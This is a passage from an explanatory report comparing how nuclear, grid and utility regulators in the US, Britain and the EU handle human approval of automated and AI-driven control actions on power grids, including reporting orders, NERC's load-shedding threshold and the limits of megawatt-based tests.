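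The scale helps the NRC prepare for applications and does not permit a plant to use any of the levels. Under the agency's long-standing licensing rules, only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls, meaning the equipment that directly affects its nuclear reaction or power level. This requirement is much firmer than "final input", but it still allows automatic protection systems, which shut a reactor down when a measurement crosses a limit. Like relays on the grid, these systems act without waiting for anyone's approval.

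### Regulators that ask before they restrict

In May 2025, Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, good-practice guidance for energy companies and their technology suppliers. The guidance adds no legal requirements, but companies' existing licence and safety duties still apply when they use AI. Ofgem asks companies to match their oversight to the risk. A British network company therefore has to decide for itself which actions need human approval, and to justify that decision if something goes wrong.

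New York's first step is to find out how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of all their uses of AI within 60 days (by 16 November). According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, they must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) says that utilities must file reports twice a year and that the commission will use the results to decide what further regulation it needs.

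The order requires utilities to report, but accounts of it describe no new limit on what software may control. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit, though at this stage the utilities supply the information themselves.

The inventory's contents will depend on what utilities count as AI. The commission's definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. On a broad reading, this includes FLISR. A utility that counts only recent machine learning might list its chatbots and inspection drones but leave out the software that opens and closes switches. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early.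 All of these uses can matter for safety, but none directly controls the grid.

A petition in Connecticut addresses human control more directly. In October 2026, the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the utility regulator to open a review of utilities' use of AI. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), the review would call for details of each AI system, including the level of human oversight. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that the petition cites statements by Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. The petition places no duty on either company unless the regulator acts on it.

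The regulator would learn more by asking which commands the software can send, whether it waits for approval, how often staff refuse, and what happens if nobody responds, because an answer such as "a human is in the loop" would give very little information.

### Which grid actions count as high-consequence

The documents differ on what a person has to do, and most of them address a type of system rather than a particular action.

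| Document | Is it binding? | Whom it covers | What it requires or advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC white paper | No | North American grid operators | The operator has the final input |
| CISA and ASD’s ACSC guidance | No | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Limited active control without a person in the loop |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for grid uses | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | People can understand, override and stop the system |
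| NRC licensing rules | Yes | US nuclear plants | Only licensed operators manipulate the controls |
| Ofgem guidance | No | British energy companies and their suppliers | Oversight in proportion to risk |
| New York order | Yes, for reporting | Electric, gas and water utilities | Disclosure of AI uses and procedures |

None of these documents lists feeder reconfiguration, load shedding or black start as actions that always need human approval. The joint guidance recommends human involvement "especially for critical OT operations and actions" but does not specify which ones are critical. The EU AI Act would give a single classification to a controller that both changes taps and opens breakers, even though the two actions carry different risks.

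This lets utilities apply the guidance to suit their own grids, but two neighbouring companies can follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same kind of switch.

NERC's binding cyber-security rules set a more precise threshold. CIP-002 sorts grid control systems by the harm they could do, so that companies protect the more important ones better. It gives at least a medium rating to a system under common control that can shed 300 MW or more of load without an operator starting it, as part of a required load-shedding programme. The rating brings stricter security requirements but does not require anyone to approve the shedding.

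The words "under common control" matter for learned software. Forty separate relays that each disconnect 10 MW can together shed 400 MW, but no single fault or attacker can trip them all. If a utility put one program in charge of all forty, it would create a single system above the threshold, and one error could disconnect the full 400 MW.

A regulator could use a similar threshold to decide when software needs closer human control, but a threshold based on megawatts alone would miss some dangerous actions. The coupler at Ernestinovo disconnected no customers when it opened, so its opening would have passed any test based on the load an action cuts off directly. A workable rule would also have to account for where the power would flow next and whether operators could safely close the switch again.
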